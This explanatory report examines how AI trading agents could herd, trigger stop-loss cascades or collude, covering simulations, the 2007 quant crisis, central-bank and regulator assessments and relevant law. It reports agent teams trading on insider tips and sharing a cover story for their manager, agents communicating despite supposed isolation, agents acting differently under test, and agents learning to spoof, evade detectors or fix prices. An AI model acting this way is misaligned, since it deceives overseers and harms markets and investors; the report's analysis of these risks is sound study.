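A limit on one agent does not control the risk of a group. Suppose ten agents at ten firms each hold a position whose daily gain or loss has a standard deviation of $1 million, the most their firms allow. If each pair of positions has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

$1 million × √(10 × (1 + 9ρ)).

If the agents' positions are independent (ρ = 0), the total is $3.2 million, because some agents' gains offset others' losses. If the positions are correlated (ρ = 0.5), the total is $7.4 million, 2.3 times as much, even though no agent has exceeded its limit.

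By the same arithmetic, n agents with correlation ρ are as diversified as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent traders. If the correlation is 0.5, ten agents are only as diversified as 1.8 independent traders, and adding more agents can never raise that figure above 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates a similar correlation for AI agents that manage household investments. The model assumes that 40 percent of the variation in the agents' views comes from each client's circumstances and 60 percent from the underlying language model. About 48 percent of the language model's part is common to all providers, a figure Kohli takes from earlier experiments, and the rest is specific to one provider. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use, so two clients picked at random would share a provider 66 percent of the time. The average correlation between views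 is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

By this estimate, millions of clients' agents have views only as varied as those of two independent investors. Spreading the clients over a huge number of providers would raise the equivalent to only 3.5 investors, because models from different providers also agree with each other. The estimate depends on the 40 percent figure, which is a guess.

Similar agents can steady a market when they agree on the right price, but they can destabilize it when they make the same mistake or all have to sell at once. In the experiments of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models varied less in their strategies than people do, but they priced the asset close to its underlying value and produced weaker bubbles.

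### August 2007

Risk limits can themselves force agents to sell together. The clearest historical example involves quantitative hedge funds in August 2007. These funds used computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against others that looked expensive, so a move in the whole market should have produced gains and losses that about cancelled out. Yet many of the funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the market as a whole moved little.

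*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that a large fund or a bank's trading desk probably had to close its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on credit investments. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed their prices up, so other funds with similar portfolios lost on both sides. Those losses triggered stop-losses and borrowing limits, which led these funds to close positions too and moved prices further in the same directions.

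According to press reports, some of the most successful funds had lost 5 to 30 percent so far that month. Prices recovered much of the ground on 10 August, which suggests that the selling, rather than a lasting failure of the strategies, had caused the losses. Funds that had already cut their positions to obey their risk limits missed part of the recovery, so losses that would have been temporary became permanent.

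In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to reconstruct the timing. They found signs that funds had been closing positions since July. A burst of selling lasted 45 minutes on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after it. Khandani and Lo infer that market makers began withdrawing capital on 8 August, leaving fewer traders to absorb the sales.

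Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative in both papers because they had no access to the funds' own records and worked from simulated portfolios. In 2007 they believed some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had understood the wider situation.

### Stop-losses that cause a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests the same mechanism with decisions taken from language models. The researchers asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that bought and sold as often as the models had chosen to. Each agent made a decision every four minutes.

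After an unconfirmed headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without agents, the headline lowered the simulated price by 0.1 percent. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10 percent on average, whichever model they used. Each agent made a small sale that its position limit allowed, but all the sales arrived within four minutes.

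Agents could also deepen a crash that someone else had started. When an outside seller pushed the price down, it fell 9.2 percent in a market without agents, 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 10.8 percent with 400 Gemini agents. Luna's agents did not react to prices alone and made no difference to the fall.

The researchers then added two kinds of loss limit to this market, both set at 3 percent. One stopped an agent from trading after it had lost that much, and it removed the agents' entire contribution to the outside crash. The other was an ordinary stop-loss, which sold the agent's shares at that point. Across the different shocks, it made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each stop-loss worked as intended for its own account, but the first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed the price down further.

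The simulated market is thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, which would not happen with a large company's shares. All the agents also use the same threshold, whereas real investors choose different ones. So the simulation is better evidence that stop-losses can reinforce each other than it is of how far a real price would fall.

### Household investments that cut risk together

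Kohli's model extends the question to a stock market of 20 large US companies, with returns drawn from actual daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Each client's agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve their holdings after the client has lost more than 15 percent. These rules are sensible protection for any one client.

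Kohli measures how far the agents' own trades push down the market over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. The fall is 0.6 percent if agents manage 1 percent of the market's value, 1.4 percent if they manage 5 percent and 2.2 percent if they manage 15 percent. Monthly reviews on staggered dates, as at a conventional automated adviser, would make the fall much smaller. With identical views, the always-on agents cause a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

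In these simulations, the fall does not grow as more clients rely on the same language model. Replacing today's dominant provider with ten equal ones changes the result by 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that likes one company's shares mostly pays for them by selling another's, so shared opinions move money between companies, whereas the risk rules make agents sell shares in every company at once. Giving the agents different volatility targets and loss thresholds halves the fall, and spreading each trade over five days cuts it by about a quarter.

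Sharing a provider matters more when that provider makes an error. Kohli gave one provider's agents an overly pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when that provider was dominant and by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider made the same error, having a diversity of providers hardly helped.

The hoaxes in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* show that both situations can occur. DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna all sold after a fake company press release. Two other hoaxes reported explosions at the White House and an explosion at the Pentagon. After these, DeepSeek and Gemini usually sold, while Luna nearly always kept its shares, in most cases to wait for confirmation.

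Kohli also simulated past crises with the agents managing 10 percent of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash, when the simulated index fell 39.7 percent, by another 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, however, the market fell slightly less with the agents than without them. They sold early in that long decline and had started buying again before it ended, so fast crashes are the main concern.

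The agents in this model follow fixed rules and are not language models. The model represents the investors who might buy from them in a crash only through a formula for price impact, but those investors could soften the fall by buying or worsen it by selling ahead of the agents. Nobody knows what share of the market such agents manage. The finding about risk rules is more convincing than the exact percentages because it agrees with what seems to have happened in 2007.

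Central banks are building a simulation that could test these results with actual language models. *Project Logos* (2026) is run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will give the same portfolio decisions to rule-based managers and to managers that use language models, and study how each group responds to constraints over time. BIS also plans to examine what amplifies the managers' reactions under stress and which interventions change those reactions. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results.

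### A breach that takes two

None of the agents described so far needed a partner to break a rule or to sell. In a joint breach, however, an agent exceeds its limit only if it expects another agent to do the same.

Suppose agents A and B work for different firms, and each has a position limit. If both buy beyond their limits, they can inflate a price bubble and profit from it, like Dou and colleagues' planning agents. If only one exceeds its limit, the price hardly moves and that agent gains nothing. Let F be the penalty each expects when both exceed their limits, and count profits in units of $10,000.

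| | B complies | B exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 1 each | 1 for A, 0 for B |
| A exceeds its limit | 0 for A, 1 for B | 2 − F each |

If B complies, A earns 1 by complying and 0 by exceeding the limit, so it complies. If B exceeds the limit, A earns 1 by complying and 2 − F by exceeding it. The game therefore has two equilibria when F is less than 1, one where both comply and one where both exceed the limit. When F is greater than 1, the only equilibrium is for both to comply.

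The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a fine of $100,000 and a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $5,000, so F is 0.5 and each agent earns 1.5 from a joint breach. To rule out a joint breach, the authorities would have to detect more than 10 percent of breaches or raise the fine above $200,000.

Smaller penalties still help by making the breach riskier to start. If A thinks that B will exceed its limit with probability q, exceeding earns A an average of q(2 − F), which beats complying only if q is greater than 1/(2 − F). A therefore needs to be more than 50 percent sure that B will exceed its limit when there is no penalty, and more than 67 percent sure when F is 0.5.

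This makes a joint breach hard to discover by trial and error. Two RL agents that start by choosing at random would each find the other over its limit half the time. If F is 0.5, exceeding the limit would then earn 0.75 on average and complying would earn 1, so both would probably learn to comply.

Language-model agents that can exchange messages can coordinate a breach more easily, because one can propose it to the other. The other has some reason to believe the proposal, since an agent that plans to comply earns 1 whatever its partner does and so gains nothing by luring the partner over the limit. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol profited when it broke the price agreement it had proposed to its vending-machine rivals. A joint breach also doesn't need the threat of a price war to sustain it, because an agent that returned to its limit alone would reduce its own profit from 1.5 to 1.

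Now suppose that an agent can move the price alone, so that exceeding its limit earns 2 − F whatever the other agent does. Whenever F is less than 1, each agent independently exceeds its limit. Position records would look the same as before, with both agents over their limits, but the agents would not be coordinating.

A forced-deviation test that made A comply with its limit could show whether the breach depended on both agents or each profited from it alone. If it depended on both, B should also return to its limit once it learned that A had done so. If B profited alone, it would continue. A hard block on A is enough in the first case, because it removes B's reason to exceed its limit, but both agents need a block if each profits alone.

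Agents can jointly breach risk limits only where an agent can choose to break its limit, because a hard block that works stops an order even if the agents have agreed on it.

### What experiments have tested

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which trading agents jointly resist their risk limits or bargain together for higher ones. The wider evidence is also limited. *Agentic Trading*, a May 2026 survey of language-model traders, found the field lacked studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market.

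The closest result comes from the insider-trading scenario, which Onyame and colleagues also gave to teams of three agents running the same model. One agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided on the trade and reported to the manager. The teams traded on the tip in 68.2 percent of runs, nearly twice the rate of single agents. In a condition the paper calls existential pressure, the rate was 41.5 percent for single agents and 95.6 percent for teams. Some teams developed a shared cover story for the manager.

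This is a group breaking a rule, but it differs from a joint breach of risk limits because the rule banned insider trading, only one agent placed the trade, and all three worked for the same firm. The team's roles may also explain part of the increase. The information agent's job included passing on both private and public signals, so the tip may have looked to the decision-maker like ordinary research from a colleague.

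The agents also did not need to negotiate. With one of the models, the researchers compared a one-way chain of messages with an open discussion. Under existential pressure, the agents kept up a deception throughout the manager's questioning in 85 percent of chain runs and 78 percent of discussion runs. In the chain, later agents could not reply to earlier ones before the trade. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dividing a decision among agents weakens a rule than that agents conspire against it.

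Outside finance, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation meant to keep them isolated. A trading firm should therefore test whether its agents are isolated. The finding does not show that agents at rival firms would coordinate, since these agents all came from one company and were not competing for trading profits. It also does not show that agents able to communicate would use that ability to exceed a risk limit.

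## The assessments of central banks and market regulators

Officials have few experiments to go on, so they must judge the danger of coordinated trading agents from theory, simulations and past crises. Most of their warnings since 2024 concern herding. Some also mention collusion, and the most detailed argument that agents could collude concerns a kind that firms had not yet deployed.

### A value trader and a flow trader

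That argument comes from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the UK's financial system. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he considered what would happen if neural networks chose and executed trading strategies themselves. He called the speech "an extended thought experiment", presented it as his own view, and said the risks came from possible future agents, not from anything he saw in the market.

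Hall treats a market as a machine that turns information into prices. The prices are only roughly right, partly because traders miss some information and partly because constraints, such as stop-losses or a fund's mandate, force some of them to buy or sell. Value traders profit from the missed information, while flow traders profit from predicting what others will buy or sell. If a share is already cheap but a large fund is about to sell more of it, a value trader buys and a flow trader sells, and the flow trader's selling pushes the price further from the share's true value.

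Hall calls his imagined value-trading network "Val". It would learn from past prices and economic data, outperform human traders and attract their capital, until programs like it dominated the market. Prices would usually be more accurate, but Hall fears the market would be brittle.

One reason is that neural networks can make sudden mistakes with high confidence. In 2014 researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition network classified it as a gibbon with near certainty. A tiny price change might similarly flip Val from buying to selling, and its manager could not easily tell whether Val had made an error or detected a real signal.

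Another reason is borrowing. Suppose a strategy earns 1 percent on each dollar invested, ignoring interest. To return 20 percent, a fund must hold $20 of assets for every dollar of its own, so a 5 percent loss wipes it out. If competition halves the strategy's return, the fund needs $40 of assets, and a 2.5 percent loss wipes it out. Hall, a physicist who became a trader in the mid-1990s, saw this happen at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. He notes that borrowing has to rise only "absent collusion". Value traders that colluded by trading less could keep their returns without borrowing more, so collusion might reduce this danger.

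### Why Hall expects the flow trader to collude

The flow-trading network, "Flo", analyses other traders' behaviour. Some high-frequency algorithms already do this in a simpler way. They send small orders and measure the response, or trade against a large institution's order until they detect it and then switch to the same side. An algorithm that detected that an execution agent still had 150,000 shares to sell could sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

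Hall imagines Flo learning in a market where the other agents are learning too. The agents meet repeatedly, and each one's profit depends on how the others react. In such a game, the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until a rival stops. Hall therefore expects that Flo and similar agents will collude "naturally" because they are maximising profit, without being told to.

Hall writes in a footnote that players who all understand conditional cooperation will all cooperate. This is stronger than the theory allows. Repetition makes collusion possible, but competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and noise on an anonymous exchange can hide a defection. A learning agent also has to discover conditional cooperation first, and the language model that Tran and Yu trained hardly ever tried a price war until they added examples to its training.

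Hall also worries that agents will develop signals that people cannot interpret and will influence one another's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping. For example, a market maker's agent might cut its spread every time a rival undercuts it, until the rival learns to stop. Hall says such interactions can change an agent's reward function. In the 2017 research he cites, however, one agent changes what the other learns to do, while each agent's reward stays as its designer set it. If that happened in a real market, a firm could inspect its agent's reward, find only trading profit, and miss that a rival had taught the agent not to compete.

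### Profiting from instability

Val loses money when buying and selling suddenly shift for reasons unrelated to value. Flo could gain from these shifts, and Hall asks why Flo would not then try to make them larger or more frequent.

Suppose bad news lowers the value of a share from $100 to $96, and a fund has a stop-loss that will sell a million shares if the price falls to $95. Flo borrows 200,000 shares and sells them at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price to $95. The fund's stop-loss sales then push the price down to $91, and Flo buys its shares back at an average of $92, making $700,000. The news lowered the share's value by $4, but the price fell by $9. Without the stop-loss, Flo would have paid about as much to buy the shares back as it received for them.

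Flo can do this while obeying its own risk limits, because it profits from someone else's limits. It also doesn't need a partner. A position limit would restrict how far Flo could push the price, but here Flo had to move it by only one dollar.

Hall warns that this incentive could stay hidden until a shock hits. He therefore wants stress tests to search for conditions in which an agent would amplify a shock, in addition to the usual checks on whether it stays profitable and solvent. Firms would have to repeat the tests, since an agent that keeps learning can forget a rule or pick up new behaviour from its rivals.

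Hall cited no experiment in which an agent had learned to destabilise a market. Byrd's agent had already learned to spoof when rewarded only for profit, and Dou and colleagues' planning agents have since learned to create bubbles and crashes in a simulation. The evidence for this part of Hall's argument is better now than when he made it.

### Valuing compliance or avoiding detection

Hall suggests training agents on the regulators' rule book. He takes the idea from a 2022 Anthropic paper in which a language model criticised and revised its own answers using a written "constitution". He then calls for tests of whether an agent values "regulatory compliance itself, rather than just not getting caught".

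An agent designed only to minimise fines and one designed to comply with the rules can behave identically in a test. Suppose a manipulative trade would earn $50,000 and the fine is $1 million. The first agent will make the trade if the chance of detection is 2 percent, because the expected fine is $20,000, but not if the chance is 10 percent, because the expected fine is then $100,000. The second will refuse in both cases. Neither will make the trade in a closely monitored test, so the tester has to vary the agent's estimate of the chance of detection and see whether its behaviour changes.

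Training an agent against a detector may only teach it to avoid detection. Byrd's agent learned to look honest to the detector but may still have been spoofing in a milder form. An agent can also refuse in order to avoid bad consequences, as Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to do in the vending-machine tests.

Breeden said in her June 2026 speech that some AI models behave differently in tests than in realistic use, which is a further obstacle to testing them. An agent that detects a test can infer that it is being monitored, so even a test with no visible monitoring may measure only how cautiously the agent acts when observed.

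### The Bank of England since 2024

The FPC soon adopted much of Hall's argument. Its April 2025 report on AI in the financial system warned that trading models might learn that market stress increases their profits and then act to make stress more likely. It also warned that models could help bring about collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending it or knowing about it. Like Hall, the committee was describing what wider use of AI might lead to.

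On 15 October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, the possible risks he named included herding and closer links between important markets, such as the UK government bond market. He also said the Bank should keep asking whether it had missed a risk. His testimony is consistent with his earlier speech because he had never claimed that the agents he feared were already trading.

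The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April 2026, saying that it was already running scenario analysis and simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that this testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. That focus carried over to Project Logos, the central banks' market simulation.

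In her June speech, Breeden worried that agents would respond alike to the same triggers, and that the damage would be greater if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. She did not mention collusion. She asked whether designers could build public-policy goals into the agents' objectives, and whether the whole market needs something like a kill switch. She said that relying on a person to check every action was unlikely to be realistic.

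Hall returned to the subject of collusion in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Liquidity here means traders' willingness to buy and sell without large price changes.

Two weeks later, the FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". METR's finding about the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents would be one example. The FPC linked these developments to cyber and operational risks and to firms' reliance on the same technology, so they are only indirect evidence about trading.

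The committee also judged that firms still made limited use of agents in functions that matter to the whole financial system, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, and it warned that agents could cause harm together even if each worked as intended. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 percent of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent allowed agents broad autonomy. These figures cover every use of AI in finance, but they suggest that many firms already use agents that do more than give advice.

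### The Federal Reserve and the international bodies

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned of collusion more directly than Breeden. In February 2025, when he was the Fed's vice chair for supervision, he said that generative AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", which could fuel bubbles and crashes (InvestmentNews). Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025) also reports his concern that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk.

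The first simulations by Dou and colleagues did not support what Barr said about bubbles. Their agents colluded by trading less, which keeps a price from reaching its true value rather than pushing it above that value. The later simulations of planning agents come much closer to what he described, but those agents used reinforcement learning with a planning module, and he was talking about generative AI. Language models have agreed to fix prices in auctions and vending tests, but that is much simpler than timing a bubble.

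Barr returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026 with *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year. He named collusion, market manipulation and destabilising trading strategies as dangers to guard against, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He gave more detail on herding, saying that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then spread across the market. He also said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

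The Fed had just published a survey in which 87 percent of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. The figure is weak evidence about trading agents, because the worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would pull down share prices. Herding was also the concern at a Fed conference in May. One question for the panel in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) was whether common AI models could drive new forms of it.

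International bodies have given collusion less prominence, and none of the three discussed here made collusion between trading agents a main category of risk. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, listed its main concerns as reliance on a few technology suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models and data. It also warned that AI systems not calibrated to legal and ethical boundaries could harm financial stability. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, grouped the most commonly cited risks under malicious use, problems with models and data, dependence on outside suppliers, and how people interact with AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2024 of faster and more volatile trading under stress, and of market manipulation.

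The two more recent contributions focus on other issues. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), a speech by an IMF official at the conference where Breeden spoke, discusses the high valuations of AI companies and the changing business of financial intermediation. The FSB has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, which cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management. Such practices improve control within a firm but are less suited to detecting collusion between firms, because each firm can examine only its own agent.

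### Collusion, herding and conflicting goals

These bodies emphasize different risks partly because they have different responsibilities. A central bank worries most about selling that feeds on itself, which can happen without any agent restraining competition. Wide spreads mainly cost investors money, which concerns market regulators and competition authorities more. The AFM, a market regulator, has discussed tacit collusion at greater length than Breeden or the IMF. Hall connects the two concerns by pointing out that the agents in Dou and colleagues' study also made the market less liquid. In a less liquid market, the same burst of selling moves prices further.

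Hall and Breeden both worry about agents whose goals conflict with the public's, but they emphasise different problems. Although Hall thinks other agents could shift Flo's goal, he worries mainly that Flo will deliver the profit its owner asks for at other people's expense. He compares this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world's resources doing so. Breeden's warning also covers agents that depart from what their owners wanted.

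Unless it expects a penalty, a firm has much less reason to fix an agent that earns money by triggering other funds' stop-losses than one that stops following the firm's goals. Firms also have a financial reason not to follow Breeden's suggestion of building public aims into the agents, since a firm that did so alone could lose profit to its rivals.

### How much rests on one simulation

Hall cites only one simulation of colluding traders, an early version of the study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. He otherwise bases his warning about collusion on game theory and on research on learning agents in general. Hall also sits on the FPC, so his speeches and the committee's April 2025 report should not count as independent confirmations.

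The study also fits Hall's argument less well than he suggests. He uses it to explain why Flo would collude, but the simulated agents resemble Val, because they know exactly what the asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. They also lack Flo's ability to model rivals, which Hall thinks leads it to collude. If the study is right, value traders can collude too, and with much simpler software.

Hall describes both of the study's mechanisms as natural results of maximising profit, which may be true of price triggers. But the restraint in noisy markets came from a learning error, so an agent better at maximising profit would have ordered more. This result is poor evidence about Hall's Flo, because Flo is supposed to be very capable.

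He also reports profits "almost equivalent to full cartel performance" in some environments. In the quiet market of the 2025 version, the agents captured about three-quarters of a cartel's extra profit. Agents in Tran and Yu's similar market captured much less.

Hall could have used other evidence. Cont and Xiong had already found that market makers' agents learned spreads above the competitive level, and Colliard and colleagues reached a similar result with a different design. These studies make the general concern about high trading costs less dependent on one team's work. They do not show that agents would punish a defector on an anonymous exchange, which Hall expects Flo to do.

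### The sceptics' case

Officials' own statements support much of the sceptics' case. Hall, Barr and the FPC all say that firms make little use of the agents in question. Hall notes that trading firms are cautious because an unpredictable agent can lose them money. As he understands it, firms use deep learning to research trading signals, which they then feed into more predictable algorithms, and he considers this less dangerous than letting the network trade. An agent that doesn't choose its own strategy has little opportunity to learn to wage a price war.

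Even if firms adopted such agents, the result might be less uniform than officials fear. Hall accepts that agents with different data, settings and time horizons could form a market as diverse as today's, and that new AI models might increase diversity at first. He expects, on what he calls intuition, that they will become more alike later, once firms agree on the best design and have no financial reason to pay for another. But a strategy that everyone follows usually becomes less profitable, which gives some firms a reason to look for a different one.

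Sceptics can also cite FMSB's view that colluding agents would pose much the same risk as colluding people, although RL agents would leave no recordings or chat logs. Hall makes a similar point about instability, arguing that human traders already have an incentive to amplify shocks and that regulators already police such behaviour.

Low use is a good reason to doubt that agents are colluding now, but a weaker reason to expect that they won't later. Robinhood's customers opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts within weeks, and Breeden expects use in professional trading to change quickly too. Officials also have a reason to lean towards warning, because the public is more likely to blame them for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never came. Neither Hall's 2024 speech nor Breeden's gives a probability for the danger or a level of use at which it would become serious, so it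 would be hard for later evidence to prove either of them wrong.

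## What the law reaches and which safeguards have been tested

Suppose agents at two rival firms learn to hold back their orders in the same stock, as in the trading cartel that raised each trader's profit from $64 to $72 a round. The agents exchange no messages, and nobody at either firm planned the result or knows about it. In the United States, the firms have probably broken no law. The law is less clear in the EU and the UK, but a regulator there would have a weak case.

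### Antitrust law and the missing agreement

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and these agents never made one. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the courts' caution to the difficulty of forbidding tacit collusion and of distinguishing it from independent firms sensibly taking account of each other. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

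That second reason is weaker for software. A court couldn't make a human trader forget past prices, but it could order a firm to remove them from its agent's inputs. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, that change alone ended the collusion. Removing past prices would probably do little about a learning bias, which doesn't depend on watching a rival.

US courts can also infer an agreement from parallel behaviour plus evidence that tends to rule out independent action. A plaintiff might argue that each agent passed up profitable orders, and that this makes sense only if the agents were coordinating. The firms could reply that their agents had learned badly, and the simulations of noisy markets would support that defence.

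EU and UK competition law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement but still requires some contact between the firms. Firms remain free to adapt to what they see their rivals do.

### Manipulation law

US regulators who accuse a trader of manipulating a share price must prove intent, though most courts also accept recklessness. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, need only prove recklessness under its rule against manipulative schemes but must prove specific intent under its rule against price manipulation. A program has no intent in the legal sense, so a regulator would look at the people who built and ran it. A firm that deployed an agent after seeing it spoof in tests might well be reckless. But the two agents here place only genuine orders and deceive nobody, so it is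 doubtful that they manipulated anything, regardless of what their firms knew.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, defines manipulation mostly by its effect. It covers any behaviour likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Regulators can fine a firm without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require more. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held that regulators didn't need to prove intent under an earlier version of the law either. So if Byrd's agent, which learned to spoof on its own, traded on a European exchange, its firm could be fined even if nobody had wanted it to spoof.

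Agents that hold back from trading are a harder case. If news raises a share's value by $3, two competing agents would move the price by $2 and two colluding agents by $1.50. A regulator would have to argue that the lower price was artificial even though genuine orders produced it. That amounts to arguing that the firms should have traded more, but traders have no general duty to act on what they know. The regulation also covers people who collaborate to dominate supply or demand, but "collaborate" again requires contact. No court appears to have decided such a case.

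### Changing one fact at a time

If one agent messages another to propose smaller orders and the other accepts, a US regulator has evidence of an agreement. A court would have good reason to reject the defense if the firms argued that only their software agreed, since any cartel could otherwise escape the law by delegating its negotiations to software. If the second agent refuses, there is no agreement under the Sherman Act, though the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition.

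Firms that stay silent after receiving a message inviting collusion face more legal risk in the EU. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered a case in which travel agencies received a message, through a shared booking system, announcing a cap on discounts. It held that agencies could be presumed to have colluded if they knew of the message and didn't distance themselves from it. It is unclear how this applies when only a firm's LLM agent has read the message.

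In law, whether competitors share a vendor matters less than how the vendor uses their data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) discusses the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' current non-public data to set rents. But a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

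Two trading firms that use the same language model are in a position closer to that of the hotels, unless the supplier lets one firm's agent learn from the other's orders. A supplier's knowledge can also create liability. According to Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper, it is already illegal for a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level.

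If a manager works out from the trading records what the agents are doing and leaves them running, that still creates no agreement with the other firm, because US antitrust law permits a firm to benefit knowingly from a rival's restraint. If the agent had been spoofing, the manager's knowledge could have supplied the missing intent or recklessness.

The manager's silence carries more legal risk under rules on supervision. US brokers and futures firms must supervise their trading, and regulators can punish a failure to do so without proving intent. EU and UK firms must report suspicious orders, and a UK senior manager can be personally liable for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A firm might therefore prefer not to look too closely at a profitable agent. EU rules make this harder by requiring automated surveillance for manipulation, but that surveillance looks for patterns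 such as spoofing, which two agents that trade too little don't produce.

### Controls built for one runaway agent

EU and US regulators already require the pre-trade limits described at the start, and the EU also requires a kill function. EU firms must monitor their algorithms in real time, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem and assess their controls every year. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, a broker's chief executive must certify the controls annually.

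These rules suit failures like the one at Knight Capital, a US broker, in August 2012. In 45 minutes, its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The warning signs were all inside one firm: too many orders, a growing position and rising losses. A working limit on any of them could have stopped the software.

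The two colluding agents would trigger none of these controls, because each firm would see only small orders and steady profits. Even when agents coordinate by trading more, as in a bubble, each firm sees only its own share of the buying. An exchange or regulator can combine the firms' records, but to detect coordination it would also need to know what competitive trading looks like.

### The CFTC's forum and the UK's position

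Current rules are also based on the assumption that regulators know who is trading. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chair, made this point at a public forum on 28 October 2026, the first in a series that the CFTC (2026) describes as roundtables on technologies transforming US financial markets. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), the agenda had one session on advanced AI in derivatives markets and another on agents that carry out transactions, including which CFTC requirements apply when an agent acts for somebody else.

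EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) describes Selig's example of a refrigerator that earns interest-like rewards on cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. He asked whether its developer must register with the CFTC, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. The article also reports a warning that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways, and that their speed could complicate surveillance. It does not mention collusion.

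The forum produced no rule, and its agenda had proposed none, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). He has also indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice (Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*). The new rules that the CFTC proposed on 3 December are meant to protect retail traders. Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) links them to the growth in retail trading and does not mention agents.

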